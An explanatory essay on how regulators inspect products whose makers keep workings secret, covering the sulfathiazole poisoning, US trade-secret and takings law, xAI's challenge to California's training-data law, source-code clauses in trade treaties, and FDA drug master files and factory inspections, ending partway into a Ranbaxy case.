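# Trade secrecy and regulatory inspection: drugs, banks, gambling machines, car emissions and frontier AI

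## What is secret and what an inspector has to establish

Governments inspect many products whose makers keep part of the workings secret. A drug company does not publish how it makes its drug, and a bank does not publish the formulas it uses to estimate its losses. Many developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, do not publish their models. An official judging such a product needs to see what its maker has good commercial reasons to hide. Regulators of drugs, banks, gambling machines and cars have worked on this problem for decades, with uneven results.

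An American case from 1941 illustrates most of the difficulty. In December 1940 the Winthrop Chemical Company of New York shipped 410,000 tablets of sulfathiazole, a new drug against bacterial infections. According to Time magazine, a doctor complained several days later that the tablets made a patient dangerously drowsy, and the company's chemists found phenobarbital, a powerful sedative, in them. Morten (2023), in *Publicizing Corporate Secrets*, traces the accident to a manufacturing process that Winthrop had shielded from its competitors. The machines that pressed two different drugs into tablets stood side by side in one room, where workers could easily mix the drugs up. Shanley (2019), in *Is it Time to Update cGMPs?*, adds that the company used the two machines interchangeably.

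Winthrop falsely told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the contamination affected a single lot, and falsely told its customers that the tablets had a disintegration problem. The FDA responded with a press release that gave details of the manufacturing process, including the badly placed machines. By then the tablets had been on the market for about three months. According to newspaper reports collected in *Sulfathiazole Winthrop Poisoning*, the American Medical Association counted 280,000 of roughly 386,000 tablets recovered by 2 April 1941.

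There is no firm count of the victims. Junod (2004), the FDA's historian, writes in *God, Motherhood and the Flag* that the tablets killed or injured over 300 people. The FDA's timeline lists nearly 300 deaths and injuries, and one later reference book lists at least 82 deaths. Winthrop pleaded guilty, and the fine was $15,800, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Adulteration and misbranding of sulfathiazole*. The lasting effect was on the rest of the industry. Swann (1999) recounts in *The 1941 Sulfathiazole Disaster and the Birth of Good Manufacturing Practices* that the FDA went on to require detailed production controls from every maker of sulfathiazole, and that these became the basis of the standards for all drugs.

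The position of two machines was probably worth nothing to a competitor. The room was hidden because the whole process was, so the fault was hidden along with the know-how. Trade secrets are only part of what Morten calls "corporate secrets", which include everything a company manages to keep to itself, even embarrassing evidence.

### Trade secrets and patents

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), the list of terms in the federal trade-secret statute, defines a trade secret by two conditions. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The *Guide to Trade Secrets and Innovation* from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, lists three conditions because it counts secrecy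 separately, but the substance is much the same. Almost any information can qualify, including a recipe, a customer list, a program, or even a record of failed experiments, since a rival could use it to avoid repeating them.

No office registers or checks trade secrets. A company decides what to treat as secret, and often no court rules on whether the information qualifies until somebody brings a dispute. When a company tells an inspector that something is a trade secret, the claim is therefore usually untested. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, points out that until a court rules, a firm has an incentive to treat anything that arguably qualifies as a trade secret, and may do so to withhold material it wants to keep from view for other reasons.

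An inventor who takes out a patent publishes the invention and in return gets the right, generally for up to 20 years, to stop everyone else from using it, including anyone who later comes up with it independently. A trade secret, by contrast, is protected for as long as it stays secret, but only against people who get the information improperly, for instance by theft, bribery or breach of confidence. Working out the same thing independently is lawful, and so, in general, is reverse engineering, which means buying the product and taking it apart to see how it works.

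WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends secrecy more for manufacturing processes than for products, because competitors can take a product apart. Lasting secrets therefore tend to be ones that nobody can learn by examining the product, and a regulator who buys it can learn no more from it than a competitor can.

### What each industry hides

For a drug maker, the typical secret is the synthesis route, the sequence of chemical steps that turns raw materials into the active ingredient. Analysing the finished tablet will not show a chemist how to make that ingredient cheaply and cleanly by the ton. A bank guards its risk model, the formulas and data it uses to estimate how much it could lose. A trading firm guards the code that decides when to buy and sell, because a rival who read it could anticipate the firm's orders. In a gambling machine, the secret is the game program, which turns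 random numbers into wins and losses, and a leak would help cheats as well as competitors. Car makers keep their engine software secret, including the part that governs how hard the emission controls work.

An AI company's most closely guarded possession is its model weights. A language model consists of a program that performs a long series of simple calculations and the weights, which are the numbers used in those calculations. During training, computers repeatedly run the model on enormous quantities of text, compare its output with the text that should have come out, and adjust each weight slightly. The weights contain what the model has learnt, so anyone with a copy can run the model without having paid for the training, and can train it further to remove restrictions that its developer built in.

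Stolen model weights are a finished product that is easy to copy and needs only computers to run, whereas a thief with a stolen synthesis route for a drug still has to build a plant. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a *Financial Times* report that both companies are at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Level 3 is enough to keep out criminal gangs but not skilled hackers who work for a government. The security reviews behind the report warned of catastrophic misuse if someone stole the most advanced models. Keeping weights secret therefore protects the public as well as shareholders, which is hardly true of keeping a synthesis route secret. Every additional person or computer with access to the weights, including an inspector and the inspector's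 computer, is another way for them to leak.

Competitors can obtain part of a model's value without access to its weights. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of somebody else's. In September 2026, three US security agencies said that six China-based firms had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). So even the most limited access an AI auditor might ask for, sending questions and reading the answers, has some commercial value if the auditor sends enough questions.

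Hattingh's list of trade secrets includes the model's weights, its architecture, its training data, the computing power behind it, research ideas and knowledge of what does not work. Even the fact that a company has reached some capability could count as a trade secret. Kilic (2024), in *Into Uncharted Waters*, argues that the law now overprotects such material, and that companies use that protection to block checks that would reveal bias or harm. Hattingh, by contrast, regards the secrets as valuable and mostly deserving of protection. But he concedes that a general description of a safety test may not convey how dangerous a model is, and that finding out may take access to databases or to the weights. If he is right, an AI inspector will sometimes need the items that the company has most reason to withhold.

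### Telling a regulator and telling everyone

Public disclosure ends a trade secret's protection, but disclosure to a regulator need not. WIPO's guide explains that the law does not require absolute secrecy, so a company that shares information with a business partner under a confidentiality agreement still has a secret. The same reasoning extends to officials with a legal duty of confidentiality. It underlies the confidential filing, in which a company gives proprietary information to a regulator who is legally barred from publishing it or passing it to competitors.

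Debates about "transparency" often confuse these two kinds of disclosure. A good reason not to publish a method is not necessarily a good reason to keep it from an inspector. The risk a company can reasonably fear from inspection is a leak, since officials change jobs and government computers get hacked. A confidential filing also informs fewer people than publication does, and would not have warned any doctor about Winthrop's tablets. In the United States, it is partly a constitutional matter whether a government may publish a secret over its owner's objection, and whether it then owes compensation as it would for seized land.

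Other arrangements do not give the regulator a copy to keep. In escrow, the owner deposits the secret material with a third party, who releases it only under agreed conditions, such as the owner's bankruptcy or a regulator's formal demand. This ensures that the material will still exist when somebody needs it, though years may pass before anyone looks at it. In a clean room, inspectors read the material in a controlled room or on a controlled computer and cannot take it away. (The term is unrelated to the dust-free clean rooms in drug and microchip factories.) Inspectors can see the material immediately, but they depend on the owner to put everything relevant in the room.

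### Three questions for the inspector

Whatever the arrangement, the inspector of a secret product has three questions to answer:

1. Is the maker's description of the product true and complete?
2. Does the sample behave acceptably in tests?
3. Is the product in use the one that the inspector examined?

The maker supplies the description, knows far more than the inspector, and decides what to include, so the description may be accurate but omit the fact that matters. American law had required "adequate" manufacturing methods, facilities and controls since 1938, but by Junod's account the FDA added its first set of guiding questions about those controls to the drug application only after the Winthrop deaths. By the 1950s its inspectors also had to check whether manufacturers used the controls they had described. Because the description alone can't establish this, somebody has to see the plant,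 the code or the internal records, or talk to the staff.

Testing a sample intrudes much less, because a laboratory can test a tablet or a car without knowing how the maker produced it. But the result holds only for the sample and conditions tested. A chemist who tested a sound sulfathiazole tablet from another lot would have learnt nothing about the contaminated lot.

An identity check tests whether the product in use is the one the regulator examined and approved. It is needed because an approval covers one particular version of a product, which a maker, an operator or a criminal may later replace. Winthrop's contaminated tablets would have failed the simplest identity check, because the label named one drug and the tablets contained another.

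A good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another. A slot machine can have accurate papers and excellent test results, and then receive a different program the week after the laboratory finishes. A defeat device is hardware or software that makes a car's emission controls less effective in normal driving than in the official test. A car with one passes the test, and every car on the road may have the same software as the test car, but the maker's description is false because it leaves out the device.

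### Source code, built programs and hashes

Swapping one piece of software for another leaves no visible trace, so inspectors need a special way to check a program's identity. Programmers write source code, text in a programming language that other programmers can read. Another program translates it into the built program, the machine instructions that the device runs. WIPO's *Trade secrets and digital objects* describes source code as human intent and the built program as machine execution. Customers normally receive only the built program, which people can read only with great effort, so the maker can sell millions of copies and keep the source code secret.

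An inspector who has read the source code knows what the program should do. But the device runs a built file, and nothing in that file proves it was built from the code the inspector read. The inspector can check this by building the program from the source code and comparing the result with the file on the device. This works only if the same source code produces the same file every time, which the maker must take some care to ensure.

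To compare files, inspectors use a hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents. A hash made with the common method SHA-256 is 64 characters long, whether the file holds one line of text or the weights of a large AI model. If any part of the file changes, so does the hash, and in practice nobody can reconstruct a program from its hash or build a different file with the same hash. A regulator can therefore record the hash of the approved version and leave the program with its maker. Years later, a field inspector can compare that hash with the hash of the version in use without seeing the program itself.

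A matching hash shows only that two files are identical, not whether the program is rigged. The inspector also has to be sure that the device computed the hash from the file it actually runs. This is fairly easy when the inspector can open the machine, and much harder when the program runs on a company's own servers.

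## What governments may demand, keep confidential and publish

Before an inspector can read a program or compare hashes, the government needs a legal right to make the company hand over the material. In the United States, that right is fairly easy to get. Most of the litigation concerns who else may see the secret once an agency holds it, and whether the government has to pay for publishing it.

### Demanding the information

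Many products need a licence, and applicants must file whatever the licensing law requires. An agency can also send a formal demand to a company that needs no licence. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld such a demand because the agency had authority to make the inquiry, the demand was not too indefinite and the information was reasonably relevant. American law has no absolute privilege for trade secrets, so a company can't refuse merely because the material is secret, but it can ask a court to attach conditions.

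Companies sometimes object that a duty to report forces them to speak, contrary to the First Amendment. Who receives the report matters a good deal. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, Oregon and other western states, considered a 2018 Oregon law that makes drug manufacturers report costs, revenues and prices to the state. The manufacturers' trade association, PhRMA (2026), complains in its petition to the Supreme Court that the judges applied only "intermediate scrutiny" to such a report, which requires a substantial state interest and reasonably fitted means. A law that orders a company to address the public directly may have to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a tight fit, and which few laws survive.

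### Duties of secrecy on officials

The Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of the federal criminal code, imposes a general duty of secrecy on federal officials. An official who reveals a trade secret learnt on the job faces a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal if the disclosure is "not authorized by law". The Act applies to an agency's formal decisions to disclose as well as to leaks by its staff. But Congress can authorise a disclosure years after a company has filed the information.

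Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone may ask for federal records, so a competitor could get a rival's filing if no exemption applied. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from outside the government. For decades, most courts held that commercial information a company was required to file was confidential only if its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm, or would make it harder for the government to get such information in future.

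The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much money each shop took from the food-stamp programme every year. The Court sided with the shops' trade association, holding that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is essential. Three justices would have kept a requirement of genuine harm.

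*Argus Leader* makes it easier for companies to keep information confidential, even if it isn't a valuable secret. A test result that would embarrass a company but be useless to its rivals may now qualify, provided that it is commercial information and the company keeps such information private. A 2016 amendment still limits this somewhat, because it allows agencies to withhold information only if they foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects. Courts have disagreed about what this means for business records.

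The exemption permits but does not require an agency to withhold a record, as the Supreme Court explained in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979). A separate law, the Trade Secrets Act, prohibits releasing it. The Court also held that a company cannot sue under that Act, though it can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release its filing.

### Monsanto and the broken promise

If Congress authorises publication, the company's main protection is the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The leading case on trade secrets is the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984).

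Monsanto had to register its pesticides with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it could sell them. It had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental studies it filed to register them. The case concerned these studies rather than the chemical formulas, which the law protected separately. The studies were valuable to competitors because a company that could rely on them would not have to repeat the work.

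In 1978 Congress allowed the EPA to consider such studies from one company when it judged a rival's application. For a new active ingredient, it could do so only after ten years of exclusive use. For fifteen years after a study was filed, the rival had to offer compensation, and binding arbitration settled the amount if the two companies could not agree. The EPA could also release health, safety and environmental data to the public, but not to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies. Manufacturing and quality-control processes stayed confidential unless disclosure was necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk to health or the environment.

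Monsanto sued, and a trial court struck the provisions down. The Supreme Court first considered whether the data were property. State law generally decides that, and Missouri treated trade secrets as property. The justices added that a trade secret resembles tangible property, since an owner can sell it or place it in a trust, and it passes to a trustee if the owner goes bankrupt. The Takings Clause therefore applied.

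Whether the government had taken the property depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it filed the data. The answer varied by filing date because the pesticide law had changed twice.

| Date of filing | What the pesticide law provided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about the use or release of safety data | No taking |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The company could mark data as trade secrets; the EPA could not publish them or use them for a rival without consent | A taking, unless the company received adequate compensation |
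| From 1 October 1978 | Use and publication on stated terms | No taking |

In the middle period, the government had made an explicit promise, and Monsanto had relied on it when handing over its data. If the EPA now used the 1978 powers on those data, it would break that promise and have to pay Monsanto. The company still had to show that the data were trade secrets under Missouri law and that it had marked them as such when filing them. After 1978, Monsanto knew the terms, and the Court saw a voluntary exchange of data for the right to sell, as long as those terms were rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

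The result for the earliest period is harder to defend. No law then authorised the EPA to publish Monsanto's data, and the Trade Secrets Act made unauthorised disclosure a crime. The majority held that the Act was "not a guarantee of confidentiality", and that a company in a heavily regulated industry had to allow for a change of policy. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed. She asked why a general law with criminal penalties should give a company less reason to expect secrecy than a clause in the pesticide law that, in most cases, carried no penalty. The trial court had also found that the government's policy before 1970 was to keep such data confidential. Her argument seems stronger, but the majority's view is the law, so the Trade Secrets Act on its own gives a company no claim to compensation if Congress later authorises disclosure.

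The trial judge saw no use in publication, since the EPA checked every pesticide and approved its label. The Supreme Court left Congress to decide how much should be disclosed, but remarked that publication can be "an effective check" on the EPA's decisions. When a filing is confidential, outsiders cannot check whether the regulator has read it properly.

Monsanto also failed to get the provisions blocked. The Constitution does not require the government to pay in advance, so a company that can sue the federal government for compensation afterwards usually cannot stop the disclosure. This is a serious limitation for a company whose secret is worth more than any court is likely to award.

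### Penn Central and the total wipeout

The expectations that decided *Monsanto* are one of three factors that courts weigh when a regulation reduces the value of property without seizing it. The factors come from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which the city had stopped a railway company from putting an office tower on top of Grand Central Terminal. A court considers:

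- the economic damage to the owner;
- the interference with reasonable expectations on which the owner had invested;
- the "character" of the government's action, roughly how closely it resembles an outright seizure.

Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, admits that the meaning of the third factor is often mysterious.

If a regulation removes all economically beneficial use of a property, the owner is entitled to compensation without any weighing by the court. Publishing a trade secret seems to fit this "total wipeout" rule, because it ends the secret's protection. The owner can still use the information, but in *Monsanto* the Supreme Court called this irrelevant, because the property's value came from the owner alone having it. However, courts developed the rule in disputes about land. If it applied to secrets, the government would owe compensation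 under every law that made one public, however strong the public's need to know.

Judges disagreed on this point in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to file the ingredients of each brand in order of weight. The state could publish the lists if it found that doing so could reduce risks to public health. The federal appeals court for New England struck down the law, but the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. By Musser's account, one applied the total wipeout rule. The other thought that the rule should cover only land and found a taking under the *Penn Central* factors. One passage in the case would require a state to show "more than a possible beneficial effect" before it destroys valuable secrets.

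Musser knows of no other case in which a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets. He attributes the outcome to the statute having no way to compensate the companies, whereas the pesticide law had provided arbitration. Because the judges did not agree on their reasoning, *Philip Morris* is more useful as a warning to legislators than for predicting how the next case will be decided.

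The drug makers tried a similar argument in *Stolfi* and lost. Oregon's law allows the state to publish trade secrets from their reports when the public interest requires it. According to the property-law blog inversecondemnation, the state had never done so, but the trial court still found a taking. The Ninth Circuit reversed. It weighed the claim under the *Penn Central* factors instead of treating it as an automatic taking, and found that none of the factors helped the companies. Judge Carlos Bea dissented on free speech but agreed that there was no taking, because Oregon's trade-secret law had long contained a public-interest exception. PhRMA, which was on the losing side, reads the ruling to mean that drug makers can never bring such a claim, but a challenge to a power that the state has not yet used is always hard to win.

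### Secrecy as the price of a licence

If a company has no claim after being told that the agency may publish, legislators can easily avoid the Takings Clause. They can require the information as a condition of a licence without promising to keep it confidential. Musser recommends roughly this to people who draft AI laws, but he warns that scholars disagree about how far it would work. Some hold that without such a promise, a company has no claim if the government later publishes what it filed. Others invoke the doctrine of "unconstitutional conditions", which limits a government's power to grant a benefit on condition that the recipient give up a constitutional right.

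The main question is whether permission to sell a product is a benefit the state confers or a freedom the seller already has. When Monsanto complained of an unconstitutional condition, the Supreme Court answered that the government could plainly restrict the sale of pesticides, and that the company evidently found the bargain acceptable, since it had continued to expand its research and file data after 1978. Monsanto's conduct is weaker evidence of this than the Court supposed, because a company that can't afford to leave the American market will also accept very bad terms.

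The Supreme Court later narrowed this argument in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). The government had required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop and, relying on *Monsanto*, argued that they had accepted this requirement by choosing to sell raisins. The Court refused to treat the sale of ordinary produce as a special government benefit. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about dangerous products whose makers had to disclose information about the dangers.

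A law that requires a frontier AI company to provide evidence about dangerous capabilities would resemble the pesticide case. A law that makes every developer publish commercial details to help customers choose would be closer to the raisin case, though the comparison is not exact because the growers lost actual fruit.

### xAI's challenge in California

The courts are now hearing a dispute of the second kind. California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, any personal information in them, and how the developer cleaned the data. The law covers systems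 released since January 2022 and has no exception for trade secrets.

Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), it asked the court to suspend the law while the case continued. It argued that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets because rivals could use them to find gaps in their own training. It said publication would be an automatic taking because it would destroy the company's right to exclude others from this information. Failing that, it argued that all three *Penn Central* factors favoured xAI: it had begun investing in early 2023, before the bill existed; it would lose its competitive edge; and the benefit would go to its competitors, since consumers care how well a model works and can do little with technical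 details about data.

Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that a summary at this level would reveal a secret. A developer can disclose that it filters its data without describing the filter that gives it an advantage, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries. He knows of nobody who has won a trade-secret case on the automatic theory. In *Philip Morris*, only one of the two judges in the majority accepted it. California already requires disclosures about cleaning products, cookware and pesticides, so a new industry could hardly expect to escape regulation.

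But Hattingh concedes to xAI that the public's interest in training data is less obvious than its interest in, for example, food ingredients, and that a filing with a regulator might satisfy part of it. He also finds the backdating awkward. California can argue that disclosure is a condition of doing business in the state, which a company can avoid by staying out, but a company that released a model in 2023 cannot go back and change that decision.

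Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets. But xAI had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large or small, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive, and it conceded in its complaint that many AI companies use overlapping data. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) quotes the judge's objection to xAI's "generalized, abstract" pleading. According to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, he also noted that the company could sue for compensation if a taking occurred later, much the same answer that Monsanto received.

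The ruling therefore leaves open whether a developer that clearly described its secret could win, but it shows that a broad claim of secrecy can fail when a judge asks for details.

xAI's free-speech argument came closer to succeeding. The judge saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but not the likelihood that an injunction requires. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech because they help customers compare products. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, even though the law makes companies address the public directly.

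xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that California's lawyers again said xAI had not identified a specific secret that it would have to publish. Judge Danielle Forrest asked them where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had issued no decision by 28 November, and the law remained in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so the constitutional questions may stay open even after a ruling.

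Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that lawyers fear a ruling for the company could undo other disclosure rules. The free-speech claim is the greater threat to those rules because it does not depend on the information being a trade secret. Legislators can more easily reduce the risk of a takings claim, for instance by letting developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, as California's frontier-safety law SB 53 does.

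### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

Governments have also used treaties to limit their own power to demand secrets. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, signed in 2016 and now in force as the CPTPP without the United States, bars its members from requiring access to source code as a condition for the import, sale or use of another member's software. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), in force since 2020, extends the ban to algorithms expressed in source code. Under the agreement, an algorithm is a defined sequence of steps taken to solve a problem or obtain a result.

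The clauses address a real problem. In 2014 China's banking regulator issued rules that would have required suppliers of bank technology to file their source code, and it suspended them the next year after foreign companies and governments protested. A company facing such a demand may reasonably fear that officials will pass its code to a domestic competitor, or to an intelligence service that would look for weaknesses to exploit. American penalties for leaks do not protect it from a foreign official. A treaty also protects small exporters, which cannot bargain with a large state by themselves.

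The case against the clauses depends largely on their exceptions. Under the USMCA, a regulator or court may still require a company to make source code available for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. This plainly covers an inquiry into a suspected defeat device. It less clearly covers a rule requiring code review of every product of some type before sale, without any suspicion of wrongdoing. The exception also doesn't mention independent auditors or researchers. The CPTPP has no comparable exception for regulators, but its clause covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure, and the agreement includes general exceptions for purposes such as protecting health.

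Critics say such promises have already weakened the EU AI Act. Kristina Irion, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, warned in 2021 that the source-code clause the EU was seeking in world trade talks would restrict its freedom to require outside audits of AI. The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the Act gave market authorities access to a high-risk AI system's source code when they needed it to assess whether the system complied with the law. The final 2024 Act also requires that they first exhaust tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or find them insufficient.

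The Act became narrower in the way Irion feared, but the evidence that trade agreements caused the change is only circumstantial. Software companies had lobbied against source-code access on ordinary trade-secret grounds, and EU law in any case tends to require officials to try less intrusive measures first. The Act still permits access that the strictest reading of a source-code clause would forbid.

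Negotiators have since become more willing to let regulators see source code. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for a source-code clause in the world trade talks, citing the need for room to regulate technology companies, and the July 2024 text has no such clause. The EU's agreement with New Zealand, in force since 2024, keeps the ban but lets regulators and conformity assessment bodies, which check products against legal requirements, examine code before and after a product goes on sale, including for bias. This wording addresses the main objection to the USMCA exception while still protecting companies against forced transfers to competitors.

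The clauses may matter less for frontier AI than the debate over them suggests. They mention source code and sometimes algorithms, but not model weights, which programmers don't write. On an ordinary reading, a government that asked for weights, training data or internal test results would not be asking for source code. A developer could argue that weights serve the same function as source code in older software and deserve the same protection. No published ruling settles the question.

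## Drug regulation: confidential filings and factory inspections

Many drug companies buy a tablet's active ingredient from another company, which may want to keep its manufacturing process secret from customers. A customer who knew the process could give it to a cheaper supplier or set up its own plant. But the FDA will not approve the tablet unless it knows how the supplier makes the ingredient. The supplier can therefore describe the process in a drug master file, a confidential filing that it sends straight to the FDA. Agency reviewers read the file when they evaluate the tablet, but the tablet maker never sees it.

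### How a drug master file works

The rules for drug master files are in section 314.420 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A file can cover an active ingredient, packaging, or an inactive ingredient such as a colouring. No law requires a supplier to submit one. According to FDA's *Types of Drug Master Files (DMFs)*, a packaging manufacturer can give its information to the drug maker to include in the application. Master files are for suppliers that are unwilling to share their information with the drug maker.

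FDA's *Drug Master Files* (1989), a guideline that is still on the agency's website, describes the procedure:

1. The supplier, called the "holder", sends the FDA a description of its process and controls. The FDA checks the format and gives the file a number.
2. The holder sends the FDA a letter of authorization, which names a customer and the parts of the file that the customer may rely on. The customer gets a copy of the letter but not of the file.
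3. The customer puts the copy in its own application, where the description of the ingredient would otherwise go.
4. FDA reviewers open the file and assess the ingredient as part of the application.

Reviewers are not allowed to use the file without the letter. Johnson (2026), in *Letters of Authorization*, warns suppliers that leaving it out can ruin a customer's timetable. The FDA wants a letter even when the holder and the applicant are the same company.

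The FDA decides whether a master file is good enough for a particular drug, but it never approves or disapproves the file itself. The same file may be good enough for one drug and not for another, because an impurity that is harmless in a skin cream may be dangerous in an injection. If no application relies on a file, it can go unread for years.

The FDA does an early completeness check on files about the active ingredients in generic drugs, which are cheaper copies of drugs whose patents have run out. Chia (2019) reports that the agency completed 453 of these checks in the year to September 2019, 421 of them within 60 days. If a file is incomplete, the agency can refuse to accept the generic application that depends on it.

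A letter of authorization can also be too broad. Johnson, a supervisor at the FDA, gives an invented example in which a supplier adds a second factory, which the FDA has never inspected, to its file. The FDA rejects a customer's generic drug because of this factory. The customer protests that it buys only from the first factory, but the letter covered the whole file, so the FDA assumed the customer used every factory and process in it. The supplier has to write a new letter that names the first factory before the FDA can approve the drug.

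### When a file is deficient or out of date

If reviewers find a problem in a file, they send the details to the holder and tell the customer only the general subject. A tablet maker might learn that the FDA has questions about impurities, but not which step of the process causes them, and its product has to wait while the holder fixes the problem. The FDA says in a Federal Register notice that holders typically answer its questions too slowly for it to approve a generic drug in a single round of review. Under its latest agreement with the generic drug industry, the FDA can assess some files before the drug application arrives.

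A holder that changes anything in its file must tell the FDA and notify every authorized customer in writing. Under the 1989 guideline, the holder should give customers this notice well before the change, so that they can amend their own applications. The holder also reports once a year on what has changed, and the FDA may close a file that lacks an up-to-date report. The FDA's *Letter of Authorization*, a template for suppliers, includes a promise to report every addition, change or deletion.

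The notice does not have to explain the new process, so the customer may have little basis for judging whether the change matters. In 2011 Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese company that supplied the blood-pressure drug valsartan to much of the world, approved a change of solvent that improved yield and lowered costs. The new process produced traces of NDMA, a probable human carcinogen. According to the FDA's warning letter of November 2018, the company had not properly assessed whether the change could create such impurities. It identified the NDMA only in 2018, after a customer complained of an unexplained peak in a laboratory test, and recalls followed in many countries.

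Secrecy was probably not the main cause, since the FDA later said that neither regulators nor the industry had fully understood how NDMA could form in this process. But because the file was confidential, the regulator's chemists were the only outsiders with a right to study the new process. When they missed the problem, the customers' chemists could examine only the finished ingredient.

### Europe's divided file

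European regulators use a similar document, the active substance master file, but it has two parts. The supplier gives the drug maker the open part, called the applicant's part, which outlines the manufacturing route and lists the likely impurities, the quality standards for the ingredient and the methods of testing it. Only the regulators receive the restricted part, which contains the detailed operating conditions and the evidence that the critical steps work reliably. They send any questions about it to the supplier in confidence.

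The open part must contain enough for the drug maker to take responsibility for the quality of the ingredient. American rules do not require this division, although many suppliers give their American customers a similar summary by agreement. The European version seems better because the customer's chemists can check the impurities against the outline of the process, while the details that would help a competitor most stay with the regulator. But the supplier first decides what goes in which part, and has a commercial reason to put little in the open part.

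### Inside the factory

A master file contains only the supplier's account of its process. To check it, the FDA sends inspectors to the factory under section 704 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Any employee the agency designates as an inspector may enter after showing credentials and handing over a written notice. The inspector doesn't need to suspect a violation, but must come at a reasonable time and inspect "within reasonable limits and in a reasonable manner".

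In most food factories, the section covers equipment, materials, containers and labels. In a drug factory it goes further, to all records, files, papers, processes and controls that bear on whether the drugs comply with the law. Congress excluded some business records:

| Subject | What the inspector may see | What the law excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Nothing | Financial data |
| Sales | Shipment data | Prices and other sales data |
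| Staff | Qualifications of technical and professional staff | Other personnel data |
| Research | Data on new drugs that FDA rules require companies to report or keep open to inspection | Other research data |

Congress barred inspectors from seeing records that have little to do with a drug's quality, but it did not exclude trade secrets. Inspectors can therefore read even a company's most valuable manufacturing process, and their duty of secrecy protects the company.

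The FDA voluntarily gives up some access. Under a long-standing policy, its inspectors do not normally ask for the reports of a company's internal quality audits, though they may check that the audits took place. The agency worries that companies would stop writing honest reports if inspectors routinely read them. That worry is reasonable, but the policy means inspectors usually do not see what may be the most candid account of a factory's problems.

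After the visit, an inspector who found objectionable conditions lists them on Form 483 and gives it to the managers, who usually reply within 15 working days. The inspector also writes a longer report, and the FDA decides whether the findings call for no action, voluntary correction or official action. In a serious case it may send a warning letter, which it publishes with the confidential parts blacked out. The public can therefore find out that a factory failed an inspection without learning how it makes its drugs.

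Refusing an inspection is a crime, with up to a year in prison for a first offence. Under a 2012 law, if a factory's owner delays, denies or limits an inspection, the drugs made there also count as adulterated, whatever their quality, and nobody may sell them in the United States. This penalty matters most for foreign factories, because an American court cannot easily punish a manager in another country, but the FDA can stop the company's drugs at the border. The same law lets the FDA demand records before an inspection or instead of one.

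For many years the FDA inspected American factories unannounced but often gave foreign ones weeks of warning, enough time for a manager to repaint a room or rewrite a logbook. In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would carry out more unannounced inspections abroad.

### Ranbaxy's false records

Ranbaxy Laboratories was one of India's largest drug makers and a major seller of generic drugs in the United States. Its applications included results of stability tests, in which a laboratory stores samples at a fixed temperature and humidity and tests them at set intervals, such as three, six and nine months. The results show how long a drug keeps, which determines the expiry date on the packet.

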